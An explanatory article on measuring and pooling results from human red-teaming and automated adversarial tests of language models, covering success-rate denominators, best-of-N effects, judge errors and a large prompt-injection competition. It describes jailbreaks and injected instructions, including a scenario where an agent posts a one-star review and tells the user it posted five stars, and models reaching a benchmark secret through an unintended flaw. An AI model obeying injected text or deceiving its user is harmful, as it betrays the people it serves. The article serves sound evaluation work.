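# Reporting and pooling human red-team and automated adversarial results in AI safety evaluations

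## What are human red-teaming and automated adversarial testing?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. In AI safety, the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or a product built around one. The attack is usually text meant to make the system break its safety rules. In a human red-team campaign, people attack the system themselves, with or without tools. In an automated adversarial test, the attacks come from a program or a fixed set of prompts, and no person steers each attempt. Developers use both and often publish the results as percentages.

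*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red for the enemy's. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified systems. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

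The meaning of "red-teaming" narrowed as the term moved from cybersecurity to AI. DEF CON's attendees attacked the models by writing prompts, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that equating red-teaming with prompting drops part of what the word meant in cybersecurity. Majumdar and colleagues go further, arguing that a red team should question whether a plan is sound, ideally before anyone builds anything, and that looking for clever ways to break a finished model misses the point. That seems right as an account of the term's history, but most published results are based on the narrower meaning. Each attempt to break a finished model also leaves a record that someone can count, unlike a challenge to a project's assumptions.

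### The basic terms

As a hypothetical example, a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels and must never reveal who committed the murder. If ten readers spend an afternoon trying to make it name the murderer, they are red-teaming it. A safeguard is anything that enforces the rule, whether the model's trained habit of refusing or a separate layer around the model, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing the name. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the rules, such as a question worded so that the chatbot gives the ending away.

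In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party rather than the user. The attacker plants an instruction in material that the system will read during a task, such as an email, a web page or a file. For example, a publisher might hide a line in its online catalogue instructing a chatbot to recommend only that publisher's novels when a reader asks for a recommendation.

A judge then decides whether each attack worked. In the library, this might be a librarian who reads each reply and marks whether it spoils the book. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that takes a request and the system's response and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a rule that searches the response for certain words. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of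 successes divided by a stated total, and reports differ in what they count in that total. If the readers send 50 messages and three replies name the murderer, the rate per message is 6%. A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a model's evaluations, usually at release. The library's system card would give the 6% and describe the afternoon's testing.

### What red-teaming is for

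A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, typically under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. The definition doesn't cover how often those weaknesses show up. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes it and gives four goals drawn from OpenAI's campaigns with outside testers.

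The first goal is to discover new risks. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. The second is to stress-test safeguards. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found a family of wordings that got past its block on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. The other two goals are reasons to bring in outsiders. Specialists have knowledge that a developer may lack, so scientists helped examine how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Independent testers also make the findings easier to trust, because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues don't include measurement among the four goals, but they write in their abstract that red-teaming enriches existing safety metrics and helps create new ones.

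Testing to discover unknown failures conflicts with measuring how often attacks succeed. A tester looking for new failures should abandon unproductive approaches and focus on where the system looks weak. This makes the share of successful attempts a poor measure of the system, because it also depends on the tester's hunches and patience. If a tester finds a wording that works and sends it forty more times, the success rate rises even though nobody has learned anything new.

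According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), people find a wide variety of problems, while programs produce attacks at a much larger scale. Earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with novel attacks that failed. To address this, OpenAI rewarded an attacking model both for succeeding and for differing from its own past attempts.

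### How examples turned into percentages

Red-teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about a system's weaknesses and the kinds of attack that expose them. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly use it to measure attack success rates, which they then cite as evidence that one system is safer than another or that a safeguard has helped.

Red-teaming became automated partly because manual exercises need skilled people, extensive planning and a lot of time, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turned manual findings into an automated test for DALL-E 3. Open-ended testing by people had found gaps in several areas, including images that lend themselves to misinformation. OpenAI used the testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write more like them.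 A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten each forbidden one. OpenAI could rerun this test quickly and cheaply on later versions, and a rate is the obvious way to summarise the results.

The February 2026 system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt injection success rates from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. VentureBeat welcomed the figures, writing that prompt injection had for years been a known risk that no one quantified. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

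### Four questions to ask of any test

Ahmad and colleagues sort red-teaming methods into manual, automated and mixed, and the mixed group turns out to be roomy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has several examples within a few pages:

- Anthropic built an automated attacker by prompting a language model without safeguards to simulate a human red-teamer. The attacker may call the target up to 400 times and can go back to an earlier point in the exchange when a safeguard blocks it.
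- Gray Swan, an outside tester, ran a program that had learned in part from real attack techniques gathered in the company's public arena.
- 10a Labs, another outside tester, sent more than 6,700 "automated and manual prompts", and Anthropic gives one total for the two kinds together.
- Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours red-teaming and sent over 6,500 requests. That is close to 90 an hour, which is fast for people typing each one, though Anthropic does not describe what tools they used.

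Tests that look fully automatic also depend on people. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 pieces of red-teaming work, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including their length and whether they defined the harm in question. In an experiment, they took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers and had a language model revise them into 45 versions. The same attacking program wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models, making 22,500 attempts in all. Only the instructions differed, and the success rates varied with them. Instructions that included examples were associated with higher rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Because the experiment started from only five templates, which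 differ from one another in several ways at once, it gives stronger evidence that human wording matters than it does about which features of the wording matter.

The label "human" or "automated" therefore tells a reader rather little. It is more useful to ask who wrote the attack, whether it adapts to the system's responses, who or what sends it, and who judges the result. Applied to four common kinds of test, the questions give these answers:

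| Test | Who wrote the attack? | Does it adapt? | Who or what sends it? | Who judges it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person typing | The person | Yes, after each reply | The person | Often the tester first, then a reviewer |
| A person using scripts | The person, sometimes with program-made variants | Yes, but mostly between batches | A script | A person, a program or both |
| A program that learns to attack | The program, within goals that people set | Yes, if it sees the replies | The program | Usually an automatic check or a model |
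| Human-written attacks replayed as a static benchmark | People, at an earlier date | No | A program | Usually a fixed rule or model |

A person typing prompts by hand is the simplest adaptive attacker, meaning one that changes its next attempt based on the last response. Even in this case, it can be unclear whether an attempt counts as a break. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1, but a review of the transcripts found that Anthropic's policy permits the work in one of them. If the same person uses a script, the ideas are still human, but the number of attempts no longer indicates how much human effort was involved. For example, a reader at the library could write five questions and have a script ask the chatbot each one about a hundred different novels, producing 500 attempts.

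OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a program of the same name that learns to attack other models through self-play, a form of trial-and-error learning in which the attacker and a set of defending models improve against each other. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist and finish their original task. During an attack, GPT‑Red works much like a human tester, sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. Adapting during an attack is different from learning during training, so a trained program that sends one prompt and stops would not count as an adaptive attacker. OpenAI's researchers still built the scenarios, each of which specifies what GPT‑Red controls, such as the body of an email, and what counts as a success.

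A static benchmark, which replays a fixed set of attacks against every system tested, is the hardest kind of test to label as human or automated. Suppose the library buys a new chatbot and replays last year's fifty messages against it. People wrote every message, yet almost anyone would call the test automated. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 describes a benchmark like this, which inserts known jailbreaks into fixed requests and scores the responses with automated graders. OpenAI had first removed the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely, so the resulting percentage covers only the harder examples. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI replays jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that the model resists them, and also runs new automated attackers. A good score on the replayed set means that the model withstands attacks its developer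 already knew about. Inventing new attacks on the same model is a different test, even if both results are reported as percentages.

Reports routinely present such results side by side. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists the work of expert human testers along with more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are single reusable attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5, as SC Media reported them in June 2026, include a 5.4% success rate for an automated attacker on tasks that Anthropic called mostly simple. They also include a public bug bounty, in which about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort yielded two jailbreaks, each specific to one task. The bounty's counts don't imply a success rate of 0.002%, because each jailbreak may have succeeded in many attempts.

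Human and automated results are sometimes reported in the same form. In its account of GPT‑Red, OpenAI reports that the program's attacks succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers' attacks in 13%. A reader who sees such a pair in a system card has to decide whether to compare the figures directly, merge them into one overall failure rate, or keep them separate because they measure different things.

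## What does an attack success rate count?

OpenAI reports that GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. Many other published attack success rates are shares of attempts, or of the requests in a benchmark. Switching between these denominators can change a rate several-fold, even when the attacks and the system stay the same.

Take the library's chatbot again, the one that must never name the murderer. A reader writes three versions of a question and tries each on four novels, which makes twelve messages. Version A gets the murderer's name for two of the novels, version B gets it for a third, and version C never works. The reader could report any of these figures:

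- 25%, because three of the twelve messages worked
- 75%, because at least one version worked on three of the four novels
- 50%, because the best version, A, worked on two of the four novels
- 0%, because there is no novel on which all three versions worked

Researchers have published figures of all four kinds as attack success rates. More specific labels don't help much. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for the kind of figure that comes to 75% here, and another used it for the kind that comes to 50%. They also point out that "attack success rate" is misleading, because in jailbreak research it usually means the share of harmful goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. The 50% is also less reliable because the reader picked version A after seeing the results, and version A might do worse on four new novels.

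### What a rate is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming with a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Anyone who concludes that the new treatment is better also claims that future patients would fare similarly, and that three-year survival is the right measure of "better", regardless of side effects or cost. Nobody would accept a trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that AI researchers often make comparisons like this.

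Their remedy is to state the estimand, the quantity in the world that a rate should estimate. Three things fix it:

- The success criteria, *s*, settle what counts as undesirable behaviour. They stand for the verdict of an ideal expert who makes no mistakes.
- The goal distribution, *D*, is the population of harmful requests that the tested requests represent.
- The conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including how many tries the attacker gets.

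If the attacker gets one try per request, the estimand is

α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1 ], with *P* drawn from *D*

where *P* is a request and *L*(*P*) is the system's response to it. In words, α is the chance that the response to a randomly drawn harmful request meets the success criteria. If the attacker gets *k* tries and one success is enough, α becomes the chance that at least one of *k* responses meets them, which is a different quantity. Nobody can observe α directly. A test replaces the ideal expert with an actual judge and the population with a finite list of requests, and the resulting ASR is an estimate.

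Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that their estimands (the quantities they are meant to estimate) are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A larger sample only reduces random variation, so it can't fix a failure of either condition.

Differences in the goals can break conceptual coherence even when everything else matches. When researchers test a model on several categories of harm, nobody has calibrated the requests for difficulty, so one category may contain beginners' questions and another experts' questions. Researchers still often conclude that the model is more vulnerable in the categories with higher rates. That comparison would make sense if each set of requests were a sample of what real users ask in that category, because a higher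 rate would then mean that the system complies with harmful requests of that type more often in actual use.

Measurement validity can fail because the requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues (2024) wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of sixteen categories. In the category of political activities, one jailbreak succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Chu and colleagues took as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with the policy likely in force at the time. They concluded that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something. A model could therefore answer all ten and hardly break the policy. Validity can also fail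 because the judge is wrong about whether an attack worked, and the judge can be wrong more often for one system than for another.

Running the same procedure on two systems does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's text, the same benchmark is no longer a valid test of that model. A shared procedure isn't always necessary either. To compare toxic speech in English and French, testers need one definition of toxicity but different prompts. Similarly, a human campaign and an automated test could in principle estimate the same thing, if someone has specified what that is.

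The conditions include details that few people would think to specify. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack method against one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in six slightly different implementations. They varied details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision at which the model runs, and they regard every version as a best effort that a researcher might make. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and was 47% without one.

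### What repeated tries do to a rate

The number of tries deserves separate treatment because its effect is so large. Suppose that a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and that the tries are independent of one another. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Chouldechova and colleagues work through the case of an attack that succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01 on each of *k* = 392 attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

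Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 0.89 for their method, Generation Exploitation, on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. They concluded that theirs was more effective. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses to each harmful request, had a scoring model choose the most promising one, and counted the attack as successful if the judge rated that response a success. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they collected only one response per request. They were therefore comparing roughly a best-of-392 rate with a one-try rate.

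This means that comparing 0.89 with 0.31 can't show which method is better. Greedy Coordinate Gradient goes through 500 steps of computation to produce its single attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which it would also get 392 tries, drawn from the 500 versions of the attack that it generates during those steps.

They then reran the Generation Exploitation experiments on two Llama 2 chat models, collecting 49 responses to every request under each of 49 model settings. For the 13B model, the one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose under settings that make the model's replies more varied. Those settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. This barely changed the average, but even a slight chance on each try makes at least one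 success in 49 tries much more likely.

A separate experiment compared jailbreaks with plain repetition. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, and the best reached 0.88 on Llama 2 7B Chat. Their baseline sent the same requests once each with no jailbreak and scored 0.31 (by coincidence the same number as above). Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the same model 50 times each, also with no jailbreak, and got 0.83. They used a different judge and a setting that produces unusually varied replies, so the five-point gap between 0.83 and 0.88 isn't worth interpreting. The requests also include some harmless ones, which probably raises the scores for both jailbreaks and repetition. Even so, most of the 17 methods scored below 0.6 on this model, and even a score of 0.6 from 50 tries doesn't show that a jailbreak helps when the baseline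 had only one try.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found the same effect with a stricter judge, a language model that checks whether a response is a refusal and whether it is specific and convincing. They sent Llama 2 7B fifty harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one response per request, the judge counted no successes. With a hundred responses per request, it counted successes on half the requests, while one of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. Repetition also matters for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. According to Weights & Biases, the US government's AI safety institute found that repeating its hijacking attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

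Repeated tries can also lower a rate, if the researcher counts only attacks that work every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this stricter count, so an attack that works with probability *p* on each try has a *p*^*k* chance of success over *k* tries. If an attack works nine times in ten, its rate over ten tries is about 35% on the stricter count, but practically 100% if one success is enough. The stricter count suits someone who wants to know whether an attacker can rely on an attack, but it would be badly misleading for a harm that only has to happen once.

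### Where the simple formula fails

The formula works for one request with a fixed *p*, but a benchmark contains many requests, and some are much easier to break than others. Two benchmarks of a hundred requests can both have a one-try rate of 1% if every request in the first has a 1% chance of success per try, while in the second one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do. After 392 tries per request, the first has a rate of about 98% and the second is still at 1%.

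Real systems fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the testing company Gray Swan's benchmark of strong prompt injection attacks. The middle column below shows the formula applied to the one-try rate.

| Attempts allowed | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Reported for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
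| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is reasonably accurate for ten attempts but poor for a hundred, because by then the easy targets have already been broken and most of those left are hard to break. Extrapolating from an average one-try rate therefore overstates the risk from a persistent attacker, while reporting only the one-try rate understates it.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single *p* with a spread of values. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters that can be called *a* and *b*. For large *N*, the success rate after *N* tries is then approximately

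1 − *c* · *N*^(−*a*)

where *c* is a constant that depends on *a* and *b*. The parameter *a* describes how many requests have a chance close to zero. When *a* is small there are many of them, and the rate climbs slowly. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average chance per try is about 9%. The simple formula would put the success rate after 100 tries at 99.99%. The spread-out version gives about 74%.

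Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their predictions missed by less than two percentage points on average, against twelve for a simpler baseline. The fitted values hold only for one combination of attack, target, judge and set of requests. The predictions also depend on the tries being independent, which is a reasonable assumption for a program sampling at random but not for a person, who may get better by learning from each reply or may run out of ideas.

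Which of two attacks scores higher can depend on the number of tries, because their success rates rise at different speeds. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that Augmentation did worse than ADV-LLM on the first try but better by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues found that a ranking reversed when they changed the response budget. On the model Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and a rewriting method succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries so that readers can compare attacks at different budgets.

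A comparison with unequal numbers of attempts can still show which model is more resistant if the model that faced more attempts was compromised less often. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts, and against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with a single attempt. Matching the number of attempts can only widen the gap, and at fifteen attempts the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the method that came out ahead was also given more attempts, so the extra attempts could account for its lead.

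### One competition, several totals

Gray Swan's public competition shows how much the total matters when the attackers are human. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes it as the largest of its kind, with 464 participants attacking 13 leading models. Gray Swan designed it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

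The attacks were all prompt injections. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. A participant chose a scenario and a model, with the model's name hidden, and wrote the text that the agent would come across. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker controls the text of an existing review on the same page, and tries to make the assistant post a one-star review but tell the user that it posted the five-star one.

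An attack therefore had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final message against criteria for that scenario, such as giving the user no hint of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its message passed in about 53% of those cases, giving its published rate of 8.5%. Counting every harmful action as a success would have nearly doubled that rate.

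Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of those submissions, 8,648 succeeded, so the attack success rate is 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission.

The 3.2% is the success rate across everything participants sent, including early drafts and wild guesses. It is better for estimating how much trial and error a success took, about 31 attempts on average. The 12.8% is the share of submissions that the judges accepted, and it depends heavily on how selective participants were about what they submitted. With the same models and the same 8,648 successes, it would have been higher if they had submitted only attacks they felt sure of, and would have fallen to 3.2% if they had submitted everything.

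In its earlier competition, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The Decoder reported an average success rate of 12.7% for attacks in the same competition. The two figures can't both be shares of all attempts, so the 12.7% must come from a different total or a different way of averaging. A reader who compared this figure with the later competition's 3.2% might conclude that agents had become four times as safe in a year.

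The results for individual models vary even more with the total. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the competition and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most vulnerable:

| Total | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 0.5% of about 12,000 | 8.5% of about 19,600 | How often an attack sent during the competition worked |
| Scenarios | 35.1% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) | How many harmful goals at least one participant achieved |
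| Curated attacks replayed afterwards | 2.5% of 2,679 | 45% of 2,679 | How often attacks that had already broken some model worked on this one |

Opus 4.5 does best on every row, but the size of its lead varies. Gemini's attack success rate is 17 times as high by attempts, 18 times as high on the replayed attacks, and less than three times as high by scenarios. Someone choosing a model could accurately be told either that attackers fail against Opus 4.5 in 99.5% of attempts or that they succeed in more than a third of the scenarios.

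The scenario row (which leaves out four scenarios from a pilot round) is a best-of-many rate. Opus 4.5 faced over 300 attempts per scenario on average. If each attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, the formula would predict at least one success in about 80% of scenarios. The actual figure was 35%, so the successes must have clustered in scenarios where the model was weak. For a developer deciding what to fix, the list of those 13 scenarios is more useful than any of the percentages. DeepSeek V3.1 also reached 100%, on the 29 scenarios it could be tested on, and scenario coverage can't distinguish between two models at 100%.

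The replay row shows results from reusing human attacks as a static benchmark. After the competition, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models. They also tested models that had not taken part, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which failed on 16% of the attacks. Three of the original models and one of the new ones can't process images, so they faced only 2,449 attacks. The replay rates are much higher than the rates by attempt because every selected attack had already succeeded against at least one model.

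These rates also depend on which models the attacks had originally broken. The benchmark took 344 attacks from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from successes against Opus 4.5, because there were fewer of those to choose from. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%, and about half or more worked again on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made only of those 44 would therefore have given Opus 4.5 a rate of around 50% instead of 2.5%.

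CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a reason to hold competitions even though replaying old attacks is much easier. Models are increasingly robust to known, static attacks, while real adversaries keep looking for new ones and tailor them to the target.

### What uneven effort does to the rates

Participants chose which models to attack and how long to persist. Gemini 2.5 Pro received over 60% more attempts than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.1 was added only for the competition's last wave. The 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

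Scenario coverage can only rise as attempts accumulate, so a model that few people attack looks safer than it is. The success rate per attempt, however, falls when participants explore without success and rises when they reuse an attack that works. For several models, successes came faster after somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found strategies that worked and were applying them again. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, some of the rates would have been lower even though the models were the same.

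Uneven effort also affects any rate pooled across models. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have a combined rate of about 5.5% over their 31,600 attempts. If participants had split those attempts equally between the two models, and each model had kept its own rate, the combined rate would have been 4.5%. The overall 3.2% is also an average weighted by how many attempts participants chose to make on each model. The mix of tasks matters in the same way. Gemini's rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools, so a larger share of attempts on the computer scenarios would have raised its overall rate.

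The organisers have some evidence that these distortions did not create the ranking of the models. They found no clear correlation between the attack success rate against a model and the number of people who attacked it. The ranking also stayed largely stable through the competition, and every model except GPT-5.1 received at least several thousand attempts. This is decent evidence that Opus 4.5 was harder to break than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gives little support to the absolute figures of 0.5% and 8.5%, and it doesn't establish small differences between neighbours in the ranking.

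In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the competition had explicit success criteria, but its goals and conditions are harder to generalise from. The organisers designed the scenarios rather than sampling them from what criminals attempt, and the 464 volunteers chose which attacks to try. The rates describe the competition very well, but it is difficult to name a wider population whose success rates they estimate.

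The organisers warn against reading the rates as measures of security in deployment. One reason is that effort was uneven. Another is that participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker usually can't. The organisers also asked for the developers' extra filters to be turned off, and most models ran without the extended reasoning they might use in practice. Each attack ran once per model, although the same attack on the same model can succeed one time and fail the next. But an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day may encounter many attacks, and then even a low rate per attack matters.

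Because participants saw so much, the organisers call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, which use only one message. That seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker who saw the same information could do better than the average participant. In Gray Swan's own benchmark of strong attacks (see the earlier table), the success rate against the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 4.7% on the first attempt, about nine times the competition's 0.5%.

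## Who decides that an attack succeeded?

An attack's measured success rate depends on who or what judges the replies. Suppose a reader asks a library's chatbot about a novel in which the butler, Mr Parkes, is the murderer, and it replies, "I'd keep an eye on the butler." A librarian who has read the book would call that a spoiler and count the attack as a success, but a program that searches replies for the name "Parkes" would record a failure.

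AI safety tests use four kinds of judge:

- An expert reads the response and decides whether it breaks the rules or would help someone do harm. Experts can take context into account, but they are slow, and they disagree about contested harms such as stereotyping.
- A rule searches the response for fixed wording. For example, it might count every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. It is cheap and perfectly consistent, but it can't tell useful instructions from nonsense.
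- A program check tests whether something happened. Anthropic uses such checks with the automated attacker that simulates a human red-teamer, to confirm that it achieved its goal inside a sealed test environment. This works for actions but not for advice.
- A model reads the response and scores it against written criteria. It can handle thousands of responses, but it has biases, including a tendency to favour its own output.

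Testers often combine methods of judging success, because a program check can pass for the wrong reason. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret as proof. Models sometimes retrieve the secret through a different flaw, so a model judge also checks how they got it. When Anthropic ran the benchmark, the model being tested also served as this judge.

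Human campaigns usually produce few enough apparent successes for experts to read them all. Automated tests can produce thousands, so a model usually judges whether each attack succeeded.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge can miss a real success or raise a false alarm. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the two errors affect a rate, using three quantities:

- α, as before, is the true success rate.
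- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge marks as successes.

A response is a real success with probability α, and the judge then marks it as one with probability TPR. This contributes TPR × α to the reported rate. The response is a real failure with probability 1 − α, and the judge wrongly marks it as a success with probability FPR, which contributes FPR × (1 − α). Adding the two gives

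expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, and the expected ASR is then simply α.

Two systems' measured attack success rates may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks on each system truly succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the measured success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different mistakes on each. The figures imply that on the first system it catches 90% of real successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes, while on the second it catches 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures.

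False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true success rate α is 0.5%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Out of 10,000 responses, 50 are real successes, and the judge catches 45 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 failures. The reported rate is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false alarms. If the developer then halved the true rate to 0.25%, the reported rate would fall only to 1.2%.

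Anyone who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

When the reported rate is low, however, the estimate of α is very sensitive to the FPR. If the FPR in the example were 1.2% instead of 1%, the same reported rate would imply an α of about 0.3%. To estimate the FPR to within 0.2 percentage points, experts would have to read roughly ten thousand failed responses.

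False alarms accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. Even if a model never complies with a request, a judge with a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors will very likely report a success within a few hundred tries. An adaptive attacker that keeps going until the judge reports a success may therefore be searching for the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

Judges make different errors on different models and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often marked one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Some jailbreaks make the target produce nonsense that judges mistake for compliance. Huang and colleagues had to filter out responses that contained only a special marker, because their judge counted them as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's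 performance separately for each model and each kind of attack, which researchers rarely do.

### A second opinion on thousands of cases

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested four families of automated attack against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. During the attacks, a fast scoring model flagged apparent successes. Three judge models from different companies then re-examined every flagged response, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak if at least two judges called it harmful. The panel confirmed 1,620 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 702 of Fable 5.

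In a later version of the paper, Franco reports that one of the three judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it reviewed. With that vote practically guaranteed, a response needed only one of the other two, so the majority rule was much weaker than it looked. Franco switched to a panel of five judges and required at least four to agree. The totals fell by 19% to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and by 12% to 620 for Fable 5.

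The later version also covers Claude Fable 5.1 and shows how the rates change with the number of judges who must agree. These figures are for the two attack families that Franco ran in full against all three models:

| Judges who must agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
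| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

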